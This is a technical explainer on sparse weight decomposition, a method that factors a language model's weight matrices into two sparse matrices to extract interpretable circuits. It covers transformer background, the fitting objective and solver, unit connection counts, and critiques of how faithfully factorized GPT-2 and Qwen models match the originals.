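# Sparse weight decomposition for extracting circuits from neural networks

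## Circuits and why dense weight matrices hide them

Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) is a method for finding the parts of a trained neural network that produce a particular behaviour. It approximates a weight matrix W from the network by a product AB of two sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero. Each coordinate between A and B is computed from some of the inputs and contributes to some of the outputs, and a researcher can score, keep or remove it as a single unit. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposed the method for language models and provides most of the direct evidence about it. SWD is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks from their weights and activations (the numbers a network computes on a given input).

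### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) write the update as hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + fᵢ(hᵢ), where hᵢ is the input to layer i and fᵢ(hᵢ) is the layer's output. Each layer's input is therefore the initial token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, so the layer can in principle use any of those outputs.

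Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several parallel heads, and each head multiplies the vector x at every position by three matrices to get a query xW_Q, a key xW_K and a value xW_V. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, after scaling and normalization, determines how much of the other position's value the head brings over. Another matrix, W_O, maps the result back into the residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are its neurons. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, write both kinds of layer in a common linear form, which shows that most of the learned computation consists of multiplications xW plus a constant.

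Much of this research uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP. Its residual stream has 768 coordinates, and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. Each block has four weight matrices, because the model stores the query, key and value weights in one matrix, so the 12 blocks have 48 in total. Yan and colleagues do much of their work on one of these, the output matrix of the MLP in layer 8, which has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, and so about 2.36 million entries.

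At the end, the network converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a normalizing function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next; lower is better. KL divergence measures how much a distribution q differs from a reference distribution p. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical.

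### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that is both sufficient and necessary for some behaviour. Researchers test both properties by ablation, which means overwriting the activations of chosen parts as the network runs and checking how the output changes. The set is sufficient if the behaviour remains when all the other parts are ablated, and necessary if the behaviour degrades when only the set is ablated. Researchers usually draw a circuit as a graph, with the parts as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

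There are several ways to replace an ablated part's activation. Setting it to zero can break the network for reasons unrelated to the task if the activation is always near some large value, because later layers may depend on that constant. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average activation, which removes whatever varies with the input and keeps the usual level. Yan and colleagues take that average over the task's training examples. Bhaskar and colleagues instead copy in the activation from a second prompt that differs from the original in one crucial detail, such as a swapped name.

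Once someone has listed a model's parts, a program can search for circuits among them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one at a time and discards those whose removal makes little difference. Bhaskar and colleagues instead learn a mask over all connections at once, which let them study CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with 3.88 million edges. They found circuits with 0.04% of those edges, or around 1,550, that matched the full model at evaluating Boolean expressions.

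The circuit is larger than that number suggests, because the edges connect large components: whole MLPs, and the query, key, value and output stages of whole attention heads. Even in GPT-2 Small, a single MLP contains about 4.7 million weights (2 × 3,072 × 768). Including an MLP in a circuit shows where part of the computation happens but not how. Ahmad and colleagues report that even heads with well-established roles, such as the "name mover" heads that copy a person's name to the output, contain several overlapping subfunctions. Extracting a circuit therefore requires deciding what should count as a part before choosing which parts to keep.

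### Why the native parts are awkward units

The neuron is the obvious finer part, but it has two drawbacks. The first is that its connections are dense. A neuron in GPT-2 Small takes input from all 768 coordinates of the residual stream and writes to all 768, so it has 1,536 connections. A circuit of a hundred neurons has over 150,000, and few people could learn much from reading a list that long.

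The other drawback is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A circuit that includes such a neuron for its role in one task also includes its unrelated functions, and ablating the neuron may disrupt other behaviour. The usual explanation is superposition. On this account, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a direction spread across many neurons, overlapping with the directions of other features. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes superposition as the idea that a dense network approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled, sparse one, and calls it a hypothesized cause. It remains a hypothesis, but if it is even roughly right, no selection of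 neurons will give a clean circuit, and researchers will have to construct better units first.

The common way to do that is to learn new units from activations. Transcoders, for example, are trained to stand in for an MLP, using hidden features that are mostly inactive on any given input. Training them takes a lot of text, and Gao and colleagues worry that circuits built on learned abstractions may reflect the abstractions as well as the model's own mechanisms. SWD gets its units from the model's weights instead of its activations.

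### A matrix product as a sum of paths

Suppose W equals, or nearly equals, a product AB. Write aᵢ for column i of A and bᵢ for row i of B. Then for any input vector h,

hAB = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + zₘbₘ, where zᵢ = h·aᵢ.

The column aᵢ is a read vector, whose dot product with the input gives a number zᵢ. The row bᵢ is a write vector, which is multiplied by zᵢ and added to the output. Yan and colleagues call the coordinate i that links the two a bottleneck unit. Each unit contributes the matrix aᵢbᵢ, which has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. AB is the sum of m such matrices.

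For example, a unit in a matrix with four inputs and four outputs might have read vector (1, 0, 2, 0) and write vector (0, 3, 0, −1). The unit computes z = h₁ + 2h₃, then adds 3z to the second output and subtracts z from the fourth. It connects to no other inputs or outputs. Ablating the unit by overwriting z changes only its own term in the sum, because there is no nonlinearity between A and B. Units can still interact later in the network, where their outputs pass through a nonlinearity.

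All this holds for any factorization of W, and there are infinitely many. For any invertible matrix R, the factors AR and R⁻¹B have the same product as A and B, so the same W can be split into entirely different sets of paths. The standard choice, which Ahmad and colleagues use, is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It makes the paths orthogonal to one another, but its read and write vectors are dense. For the GPT-2 matrix above, every SVD path has 3,840 connections (3,072 + 768), so each one uses practically every input and output of the layer. A circuit made of only ten such paths therefore still involves the whole layer.

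SWD instead uses sparse read and write vectors. The hope is that a behaviour that depends on a few inputs reaching a few outputs will then need only a few connections. Yan and colleagues measure the size of a circuit mainly by its active edges, which are the nonzero entries in the read and write vectors of the selected units. The number of active edges equals the number of selected units times the average number of connections per unit, and sparsity directly lowers only that average.

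In Yan and colleagues' main comparisons, A and B together have half as many nonzeros as W, spread over 768 units. This gives an average of 1,536 connections per unit, well below the 3,840 of an SVD path. However, the neurons themselves also form a trivial factorization, with the identity matrix as A and W as B. Each path in it reads one neuron and writes to 768 outputs, for 769 connections, about half as many as an average SWD unit. If the SWD units in a circuit have the average number of connections, the circuit is smaller than one made of neurons only if the task needs fewer than half as many units as neurons. Yan and colleagues test SWD against the SVD and random dense factorizations, but do not include the neuron basis among these controls.

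### Where the idea came from

The factorization comes from model compression. The usual way to shrink a network is pruning, which sets the less important entries of each weight matrix to zero. Boža and Macko (2024), in *Two Sparse Matrices are Better than One*, divided the same number of nonzeros between two factors instead of keeping them in one matrix. Finding the best pair is computationally intractable, so they used a heuristic that improves one factor at a time.

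Factorizing helps because a path that reads 50 inputs and writes to 50 outputs takes only 100 stored numbers but contributes to 2,500 entries of the product, so two sparse factors can reproduce a dense matrix. With half the nonzeros left in LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, Boža and Macko measured a perplexity of 5.58 on held-out Wikipedia text with factorization, against 6.33 for the best single-matrix method they compared and 5.12 for the untouched model. (Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so lower is better.) With 30% left, perplexity was 8.01 with factorization and 17.51 for the best single-matrix method. These large differences make it credible that a factorized matrix can be sparse and still do nearly the same job. But Boža and Macko wanted smaller models, and their objective doesn't reward a path for corresponding to anything a person would recognize.

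Gao and colleagues at OpenAI gave reason to expect useful circuits from sparse weights. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, and found circuits roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models of comparable loss. However, they estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same capability. Their method also produces a new model, whereas people usually want to understand a dense model that already exists.

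Yan and colleagues combine the two findings and ask whether sparse connections still help when they are introduced after training. The earlier result makes this plausible, but only experiments can settle it, because the two settings differ. The networks of Gao and colleagues learned under the sparsity constraint, so training could arrange the computation to suit it, and in the sparsest of them only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. SWD starts from a network trained without any such constraint, and in the main experiments its factors have half or a quarter as many nonzeros as the original matrix.

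### The procedure and its test tasks

In outline, SWD goes as follows.

1. Fit sparse factors A and B so that hAB stays close to hW on activations recorded while the model reads ordinary text.
2. Put AB in the place of W and check that the model still predicts text about as well as before.
3. Score every bottleneck unit for its contribution to a task, keep the highest-ranked ones, and use ablation on fresh examples to test whether they are sufficient and necessary.
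4. Examine single units: find out what they respond to, and change them one at a time.

The tasks are four short text-completion problems from earlier circuit research. Each has right and wrong answers for the next token, and the behaviour is measured as the average logit of the right answers minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Three of the prompts below come from Bhaskar and colleagues, and the docstring prompt is an invented example.

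| Task | Example prompt | What should score higher | Training / test examples for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17 | 44 to 99, over 00 to 42 | 80,000 / 12,240 |
| Indirect-object identification (IOI) | Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to | Juana, over Kristi | 600 / 200 |
| Docstring | `def resize(self, image, width, height)`, then a description with entries for `image` and `width` and an unfinished `:param` | `height`, over other argument names | 600 / 200 |
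| Gendered pronoun | So Evan is a really great friend, isn't | he, over she | 3,024 / 378 |

The greater-than task requires comparing two-digit numbers, since a war cannot end before it starts. In IOI, the sentence introduces two people and then repeats one as the giver, so the receiver must be the other. The docstring task uses the convention that a Python function's documentation lists the arguments in the same order as the function's definition. *Docstring official*, a page in the auto-circuit software library's documentation, credits the known circuit for this task to a 2023 blog post by Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak. The pronoun task depends on an association between first names and gender, and Bhaskar and colleagues built their version from the most popular American baby names of 2000.

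Yan and colleagues run all four tasks on GPT-2 Small. They leave out greater-than for the larger Qwen models because its numerical answers do not fit into a single token, so the evidence from those models comes only from the other three tasks.

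## Fitting the sparse read and write factors

Yan and colleagues fit A and B before they look at any task. The fit requires only the matrix W and a sample of its inputs, collected while the model processes ordinary text, so they use the same A and B for all four tasks.

### The objective and the Gram matrix

Let h be one of these sampled inputs, the calibration activations. For the output matrix of GPT-2's layer-8 MLP, h is a row of 3,072 numbers. The original layer computes hW, the factorized layer computes hAB, and the two should be close on average:

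minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², subject to ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K.

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a vector's squared entries, ‖A‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in A, and K is the total number of nonzeros allowed in the two factors. Yan and colleagues express this limit as a factor sparsity, s = 1 − K/‖W‖₀. The GPT-2 matrix has 2,359,296 entries, so s = 0.5 allows 1,179,648 nonzeros and s = 0.75 allows 589,824.

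A short derivation shows what the calibration text contributes. Write Δ = W − AB for the error in the matrix. The squared error on one input is

‖hΔ‖² = hΔΔᵀhᵀ = tr(Δᵀhᵀh Δ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second equality holds because a single number is its own trace, and because moving a factor from the front of a product to the back leaves the trace unchanged. Averaging over the calibration inputs gives

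average of ‖hΔ‖² = tr((W − AB)ᵀ G (W − AB)), where G is the average of hᵀh.

G is the Gram matrix of the activations. Its entry in row p and column q is the average of hₚ times h_q, so its diagonal holds the mean square of each input. Once the solver has G, it no longer needs the text. (The derivation that Yan and colleagues print leaves out the trace and so sets a single number equal to a 768 by 768 matrix. The slip doesn't affect the role of G.)

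To see what G does, suppose W sends h₁ to output 1 with weight 1 and h₂ to output 2 with weight 3. The budget is K = 2, enough for one path with one read and one write. h₁ has a mean square of 100, h₂ has a mean square of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Path that stays | Squared error in W | Average squared error in the output |
|---|---|---|
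| h₁ to output 1 | 3² = 9 | 3² × 1 = 9 |
| h₂ to output 2 | 1² = 1 | 1² × 100 = 100 |

Keeping the larger weight gives a closer copy of W, but keeping the smaller one preserves the output better because it carries a much stronger signal. The calibrated objective therefore favors the smaller weight and puts the error on h₂, which the model hardly uses.

The same holds for directions that combine many inputs. If v₁, v₂, … are the eigenvectors of G and λ₁, λ₂, … its eigenvalues, the objective equals λ₁‖v₁ᵀΔ‖² + λ₂‖v₂ᵀΔ‖² + …, and each λ is the mean square of the activations along its direction. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations, errors of +0.5 in a weight on the first neuron and −0.5 in the matching weight on the second cancel on every input and add nothing to the objective.

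A small calibration sample leaves many directions free in this way. Each token adds a rank-one matrix to G, so 1,024 tokens, the smallest sample that Yan and colleagues try, can constrain at most 1,024 of the 3,072 directions. Their GPT-2 circuits come from factors fitted on 16,384 tokens, which is enough in principle to cover every direction. The s = 0.5 factors for the Qwen models come from 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, fewer than the number of inputs to those matrices. The sample does not limit the error in the unconstrained directions, so the check on fresh text can reveal errors that the sample misses.

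G also depends on the calibration text, which comes from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, while the docstring task uses Python code. If the layer's inputs on code lie along directions that are rare in web prose, the factors will be least accurate in the directions that matter for that task. A smaller oddity is that G averages the raw activations rather than their deviations from the mean. An input that always equals 5 gets a weight of 25 even though it carries no information about the text, and a change to the layer's bias could cancel any constant error it caused.

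The zero-data variant of SWD replaces G with the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. The objective becomes ‖W − AB‖_F², the sum of the squared entries of Δ, and the fit needs no text. The resulting product AB is closer to W than the product of calibrated factors, but at high sparsity it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

### What a second factor makes possible

Two sparse factors can sometimes reproduce a matrix that has no zeros in it. Hadamard matrices give a clean example. Their entries are all 1 or −1 and their rows are orthogonal to one another. The 4 by 4 matrix H₄ is

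```
1   1   1   1
1  −1   1  −1
1   1  −1  −1
1  −1  −1   1
```

Replacing every entry of H₄ by that entry times a whole copy of H₄ gives a 16 by 16 Hadamard matrix with 256 nonzero entries. The Kronecker product, written ⊗, denotes this kind of replacement, so H₁₆ = H₄ ⊗ H₄. Kronecker products obey the rule (P ⊗ Q)(R ⊗ S) = PR ⊗ QS. With I₄ for the 4 by 4 identity matrix, it follows that

H₁₆ = (H₄ ⊗ I₄)(I₄ ⊗ H₄).

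Each factor has 16 rows with four nonzeros per row, so there are 64 nonzeros per factor and 128 in total. This gives s = 0.5 with no error. The factorization can be read as 16 circuit units, each a path from four inputs to four outputs. Each path accounts for 16 entries of H₁₆, and together the paths cover the matrix without overlapping.

Other ways of simplifying H₁₆ leave large errors. Zeroing half of its entries gives a relative error ‖W − AB‖_F/‖W‖_F of √(128/256), or 0.71, whichever half is chosen, because all the entries have the same magnitude. Truncating its SVD to rank 8 also gives 0.71, because it discards half of the 16 equal singular values. The rank-8 version has eight paths of 32 numbers each, for a total of 256, which is as many as H₁₆ itself has. A rank-4 truncation would meet the limit of 128 numbers but leave an error of 0.87.

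Few matrices can be matched this well by sparse factors. Factors with 128 nonzeros have only 128 adjustable numbers, so they cannot match 256 unrelated entries exactly, wherever the nonzeros are placed. A trained matrix falls between these extremes. On the GPT-2 matrix at s = 0.75, Yan and colleagues measure a relative error of 0.366 for the zero-data factors. For a rough comparison, if the entries of W followed a normal distribution, keeping only the largest quarter of them would give a relative error of about 0.53. Pruning would do better on a matrix with more extreme entries. The comparison suggests that the second factor gives a real but moderate improvement in how closely the product matches this matrix.

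The gain is easier to see in whole-model behaviour, such as Boža and Macko's perplexity results for LLaMA2-7B. They also removed half the weights of LLaMA2-13B and found that it still did better than the dense LLaMA2-7B, which has roughly as many nonzero weights.

### The solver

The hard part is choosing the supports, the positions of the nonzeros. If both supports and all the values of B were fixed, finding the values of A would be an ordinary least-squares problem. Yan and colleagues choose the supports with Double Sparse Factorization (DSF), a heuristic from Boža and Macko that splits the budget K into fixed budgets K_A and K_B for the two factors, then updates A and B in turn.

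Each of these updates is a regression with a limit on the number of nonzero coefficients. DSF approximates it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general optimization method. ADMM works with a dense version of the factor that fits the data well, a sparse copy Z that respects the budget, and a running total U of the differences between them. For the update of A, an iteration goes like this:

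1. **Regularized least squares.** Find the dense A that minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, (ρ/2)‖A − Z + U‖_F², for straying from the sparse copy. The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty.
2. **Hard thresholding.** Add U to A, keep the K_A entries with the largest absolute values, and set the others to zero. The result is the new Z.
3. **Dual update.** Add A − Z to U.

The total U has two effects on an entry that thresholding has removed. In the next least-squares step, it pushes the entry towards zero, and other entries change to compensate. In the next thresholding step, it increases the entry's apparent size, so an entry can return if removing it makes the fit much worse.

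An example with two weights shows why the least-squares step matters. Suppose an output equals h₁ + h₂, each input has a mean square of 1, the average of h₁h₂ is 0.8, and the budget allows one weight. Deleting the weight on h₂ leaves an average squared error of 1. But h₁ predicts much of h₂, so raising the weight on h₁ from 1 to 1.8 cuts the error to 0.36. ADMM makes this adjustment automatically. With ρ = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, starting from weights of 1 and 0, the weight on h₁ goes through 1.24, 1.48, 1.64, 1.74 and 1.79 in five iterations. In a real matrix, ADMM adjusts the whole factor at once in the same way, and the off-diagonal entries of G determine which inputs can compensate for which others.

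For the GPT-2 matrix, A has the same shape as W, and B is 768 by 768. To initialize A, the solver rescales W using the diagonal of G, so that weights on strong inputs count for more, and keeps the largest entries. B starts as the identity matrix. The alternation therefore begins with AB equal to a pruned W, apart from the rescaling, and with unit i writing only to output coordinate i. Later iterations fill B up to its budget and revise the reads to match. The final units may still partly reflect the output coordinates they began with, and a different start could lead to different units.

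Yan and colleagues publish the following settings for single matrices.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of units, m | The smaller dimension of W |
| Density of the square factor | 0.25 if W is rectangular, 0.16 if W is square; the other factor gets the rest of K |
| Outer iterations (one update of A and one of B) | 40 for GPT-2, 8 for the Qwen models |
| ADMM iterations per update | 5; the support can change only in the first 2 |
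| Penalty ρ | 1, except in the first solve of each update, where it rises to 1 over the run |
| Ridge coefficient (a small extra penalty that keeps the least-squares problem stable) | 0.01 |
| Final refit | 20 iterations on one factor, with both supports fixed |

The exception for ρ affects how freely the supports can change. In the first solve of each update, ρ grows with the cube of the outer iteration number. In a GPT-2 run, it is about 0.02 at outer iteration 10, 0.16 at iteration 20, and 1 from iteration 37 on. While ρ is small, the least-squares solution can move far from the current sparse copy and bring new entries into the support. As ρ grows, the solution stays close to the sparse copy and the supports settle.

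The final refit keeps A and both supports fixed and adjusts only the nonzero values of B. Since A is fixed, every unit's activation zᵢ is known for every input, so fitting each output coordinate is a regression on the activations of the units that write to it, about 192 of them in the GPT-2 matrix. The refit improves the values for the supports the solver chose, but it does not establish that those supports are the best ones, and neither DSF nor ADMM guarantees that for this kind of problem.

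For a single matrix, SWD ends there. When Yan and colleagues replace all 48 matrices of GPT-2 Small at once, the small errors of each layer feed into the next, so they add a round of fine-tuning. It adjusts the factors' 26,770,800 nonzero values by gradient descent to lower the whole model's next-token cross-entropy. The zeros stay fixed, so each unit keeps its connections, and the original parameters outside the factors are also unchanged. The run takes 2,000 steps, or about four passes over 4.19 million distinct tokens. Before fine-tuning, each product AB approximates one original matrix W. Afterwards it may no longer do so, because the new objective doesn't tie AB to W.

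### How many connections a unit has

With m units, the average unit has K/m connections. Because m is the smaller dimension of W, this average equals (1 − s) times the larger dimension. Units in wider models therefore have more connections at the same s.

For GPT-2's MLP output matrix, the square factor is B, and a density of 0.25 gives each unit an average of 192 writes. The reads use the rest of the budget. The counts below are calculated from the published settings, with fully dense factors included for comparison. The last column shows the average number of units whose paths pass through each entry of W, assuming the nonzeros are spread evenly.

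| Factors | Reads per unit | Writes per unit | Edges per unit | Paths per entry of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3,072 | 768 | 3,840 | 768 |
| s = 0.5 | 1,344 | 192 | 1,536 | 84 |
| s = 0.75 | 576 | 192 | 768 | 36 |
| s = 0.875 | 192 | 192 | 384 | 12 |

The factors are sparse only in a relative sense. At s = 0.5, the setting for the main comparisons, an average unit reads from 44% of the layer's neurons and writes to a quarter of the residual stream. It has as many connections as an ordinary GPT-2 neuron, so finding out what it does still requires looking at the text that activates it.

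The last column shows how far the GPT-2 factors are from the Hadamard case, in which exactly one path accounts for each entry. At s = 0.5, the connection from one neuron to one residual coordinate is a sum of about 84 contributions, some of which may cancel. A unit can therefore contain a connection that the original matrix barely has, if other units cancel it. Ablating those other units removes the cancellation and leaves the spurious connection. The counts make this possible, though Yan and colleagues do not report it, and it is a reason to test units by intervention rather than read meaning directly off their edges.

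All of the reduction between s = 0.5 and s = 0.75 comes from the reads. The density of B stays fixed as the budget K shrinks, so units lose more than half of their inputs and keep all of their outputs. The rule also limits how high s can go, because B alone would use the entire budget at s = 0.9375. The roles are reversed for the MLP's input matrix, which has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Its square factor is A, with about 192 reads per unit, so the cuts come from the writes.

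These are averages, because the budget applies to a factor as a whole. One unit can have many more connections than another, and a few have no reads or no writes. The 12 MLP output matrices of GPT-2 Small should give 9,216 units (12 × 768). Yan and colleagues count 9,208 with at least one read and one write, so the other eight connect nothing.

The model card for the released factors, *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, gives a conflicting definition of s, in which s = 0.5 means that half of all the entries in A and B are zero. The two factors together have 2,949,120 entries, a quarter more than W, so on this definition an average unit would have 1,920 edges at s = 0.5 and 960 at s = 0.75. The README of the code release, *Sparse Weight Decomposition*, does not define s. The evidence favours the definition relative to W. Yan and colleagues give it as an explicit formula, and it closely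 fits one of their results. A greater-than circuit at s = 0.75 has 12,303 active edges, and 16 units of 768 edges would have 12,288. This match does not prove it, because units differ in size and 12 or 13 larger units could reach the same total. Counting the nonzeros in the released files would show which definition is correct. The published circuit sizes hold under either definition, since active edges are counted from the nonzeros and not calculated from s.

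The number of units matters as much as the sparsity. AB needs at least 768 units to reach the full rank of the GPT-2 matrix. More units would divide the same total number of edges into smaller groups, so 3,072 units at s = 0.5 would average 384 edges each. More units might also suit the superposition hypothesis better. If the layer handles several thousand features, 768 units cannot provide one for each, and some units will have to mix features as neurons do. The transcoders that Yan and colleagues train on the same matrix have 3,072 or 12,288 hidden features. Their sparsity sweeps for SWD change K but keep m at 768, so the sweeps don't show whether more and smaller units would produce smaller circuits.

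## Checking that the factorized model still behaves like the original

Once AB replaces W, every later step uses the altered model, including ranking units with gradients and measuring the effect of ablating them. A circuit therefore describes the original model only to the extent that the two models compute the same thing. The circuit tests can't detect a difference, because Yan and colleagues measure sufficiency against the altered model's own task margin (the average logit of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones). Suppose the original has a margin of 4 on the IOI prompts, factorization cuts it to 2, and a circuit keeps all of that 2. The circuit gets a perfect score even though its margin is half the original model's.

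They use the same check to decide which methods to compare. With some labeled exceptions, they compare circuits only between replacements whose cross-entropy on held-out text differs by at most 0.001. Many of the replacements raise cross-entropy by about that much relative to the original model. Under this rule, a perfect copy of GPT-2 and the main SWD replacement would count as equally faithful.

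### Measures of agreement

The main measure is the CE delta, the replacement's next-token cross-entropy minus the original's on the same text. It shows whether the replacement predicts text worse on average, but improvements at some positions can cancel losses at others. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each of two positions, and the original gives each token a probability of 0.5. The replacement gives the correct token 0.8 at the first position and 0.3125 at the second. Both models have an average cross-entropy of 0.693, so the CE delta is zero even though their predictions differ at both positions.

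KL divergence compares the two full distributions at each position, with the original as the reference. It averages about 0.15 in this example. KL is never negative, so a change at one position can't offset a change at another. To see how it relates to the CE delta, let p be the original's distribution in some context, q the replacement's, and t the true distribution of next tokens. Then

expected CE delta = Σ t·log(p/q) = KL(p‖q) + Σ (t − p)·log(p/q).

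The last term is negative when the replacement raises the probability of tokens to which the original assigns too little. A CE delta near zero can therefore mean that the two models make similar predictions, or that their predictions differ and the replacement's are better for some tokens and worse for others.

The third measure, relative output error, uses only the output of the replaced layer. It is ‖Y_rep − Y_orig‖_F² / ‖Y_orig‖_F², where each row of Y is the layer's output on one held-out token. It detects local damage that later layers compensate for, but doesn't show whether that damage matters. The denominator includes any part of the output that is constant across tokens. If the average output accounts for 90% of the output's squared norm, replacing every output with that average gives an error of only 0.1, even though it removes everything that depended on the input.

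All of these are averages over ordinary text. A CE delta of 0.001 could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from a drop of one unit in log-probability on one token in a thousand. If those rare tokens are argument names in Python docstrings, an average over educational web pages will barely change. Comparing the task margins of the original and the replacement on the task prompts would be a more direct check.

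### Results for one matrix

Yan and colleagues replace one MLP output matrix in each of five models and measure the CE delta on FineWeb-Edu text that they did not use for calibration. The values below are for the factors they later extract circuits from. The model cards for the released factors, *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* and veri-safe's *SWD Checkpoints for Qwen2.5-3B*, list the same numbers.

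| Model and layer | Tokens, s = 0.5 | CE delta, s = 0.5 | Tokens, s = 0.75 | CE delta, s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 16,384 | 0.000889 | 16,384 | 0.008292 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 12 | 1,024 | 0.001222 | 1.05 million | 0.005010 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14 | 1,024 | 0.000733 | 1.05 million | 0.001222 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 18 | 2,048 | 0.000733 | 1.05 million | 0.000611 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 31 | 2,048 | −0.000427 | 1.05 million | −0.000448 |

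For GPT-2, the s = 0.5 factors raise perplexity by about 0.09% and the s = 0.75 factors by about 0.83%. When Yan and colleagues replace the same matrix with an exact SVD, which should change nothing, the CE delta is only 0.0000016, so rounding error doesn't explain these increases. SWD needs a few thousand tokens to reach this level, compared with about a million for transcoders. The methods rank in the same order by KL divergence and relative output error as they do by CE delta.

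Only the GPT-2 row isolates the effect of sparsity. In the Qwen models, the sparser factors also used 500 to 1,000 times as much calibration text, which may explain why the sparser replacement of the 3B model does slightly better. That difference may also be too small to be meaningful. All six Qwen2.5 deltas are whole multiples of about 0.000122, which suggests that rounding limited their precision. If so, the two results for the 3B model differ by only one rounding step.

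The negative deltas for Qwen3.5-27B mean that the replacement predicts the test text slightly better than the original. This does not make it a closer copy than a replacement with a delta of zero. Similar effects occur with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. *Prisma* (2025) describes lower loss after inserting SAE reconstructions into the image model CLIP, and suggests that the reconstruction may remove noise. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports the same effect for next-token prediction. Chance is at least as good an explanation for deltas of 0.0004, for which Yan and colleagues give no error bars. The deltas have the same sign in both settings, but this is weak evidence against chance because both use the same evaluation text.

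A good result here also doesn't show that the units are useful. As a control, Yan and colleagues factorize the GPT-2 matrix exactly through random orthogonal directions. Those units have no special connection to anything the model learned, yet the replacement matches the original up to rounding error. Similarly, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose output directions could move only slightly from random starting points came close to fully trained ones on cross-entropy and KL, and sometimes did better. Fidelity is necessary for interpreting the units, but other tests are needed to show that they are useful.

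### The missing ablation baseline

The deltas generally get smaller as the models get larger, but this may not mean that SWD scales well, because a single matrix also tends to matter less in a larger model. If removing the matrix's contribution would barely change the loss, almost any replacement would have a delta near zero.

The way to find out is to mean-ablate the matrix's whole output and measure the loss again. Dividing one delta by the other gives a common measure from SAE research:

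CE recovered = 1 − (CE delta of the replacement) / (CE delta of the ablation).

The SWD delta of 0.0009 for GPT-2 would mean 99% recovery if ablating the matrix gave a delta of 0.09, but only 50% if it gave 0.0018. Yan and colleagues do not report this ablation for any of the models, and the model cards do not list it. The README of the code release, *Sparse Weight Decomposition*, mentions tables of the plotted results and an evaluation of cross-entropy, KL and reconstruction error, but no such baseline. Measuring it would take little compute, since it requires only one average and one more pass over the evaluation text, with no factorization. Without it, the 27B result shows that the replacement did not measurably worsen average prediction, but it is weak evidence that the factors preserve what the matrix does.

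The choice of ablation matters too. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses zero ablation as the baseline, which can make a poor replacement look excellent. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), zeroing the output of GPT-2 Small's first MLP raises cross-entropy from 3.12 to 132.27. Against that baseline, a replacement that raised the loss by 1, nearly tripling perplexity, would still recover 99% of the loss. The first MLP is an extreme case, so this is weak evidence about layer 8. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mean ablation instead, which is harder to beat because the mean already includes whatever is common to most inputs.

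Another option is to avoid ablation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes converting the loss after replacement into the training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. This gives a CE delta a practical scale, but it does not show how much a particular matrix matters, which is the main thing to find out when SWD is applied to one matrix.

### Close in weights or close in behaviour

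Results for zero-data SWD show that a smaller weight error does not guarantee behaviour closer to the original model's. On the GPT-2 matrix at s = 0.75, Yan and colleagues measure a relative weight error of 0.366 for the zero-data factors and 0.415 for the calibrated ones. The zero-data product is closer to W at every sparsity they test, from 0.125 to 0.875, but at high sparsity the calibrated replacement has lower cross-entropy.

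The order reverses because each version does better on the quantity it minimises. In squared terms, the calibrated product has about 29% more weight error (0.172 against 0.134), but most of that error can lie in directions where the layer's inputs are weak. An invented example shows the size of the effect. The input directions are divided into two halves that contribute equally to the squared size of W, and the mean squared activation is 99 times as large along the first half as along the second.

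| | Weight error, strong half | Weight error, weak half | Total | Relative output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-data | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Calibrated | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.172 | 0.043 |

The calibrated version approximates the matrix less closely but has less than a third of the output error. The advantage shrinks at low sparsity, where the budget is large enough to fit both halves well.

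The replacement raises cross-entropy by only about 0.008, even though its weight error is 0.415. The weight errors may have little effect on the layer's output for the inputs it actually receives, or the layer may matter little to average loss on web text. Relative output error helps separate these explanations because it measures the effect of the errors on real inputs but does not depend on how much later layers use the output. The ablation baseline would test the second explanation directly.

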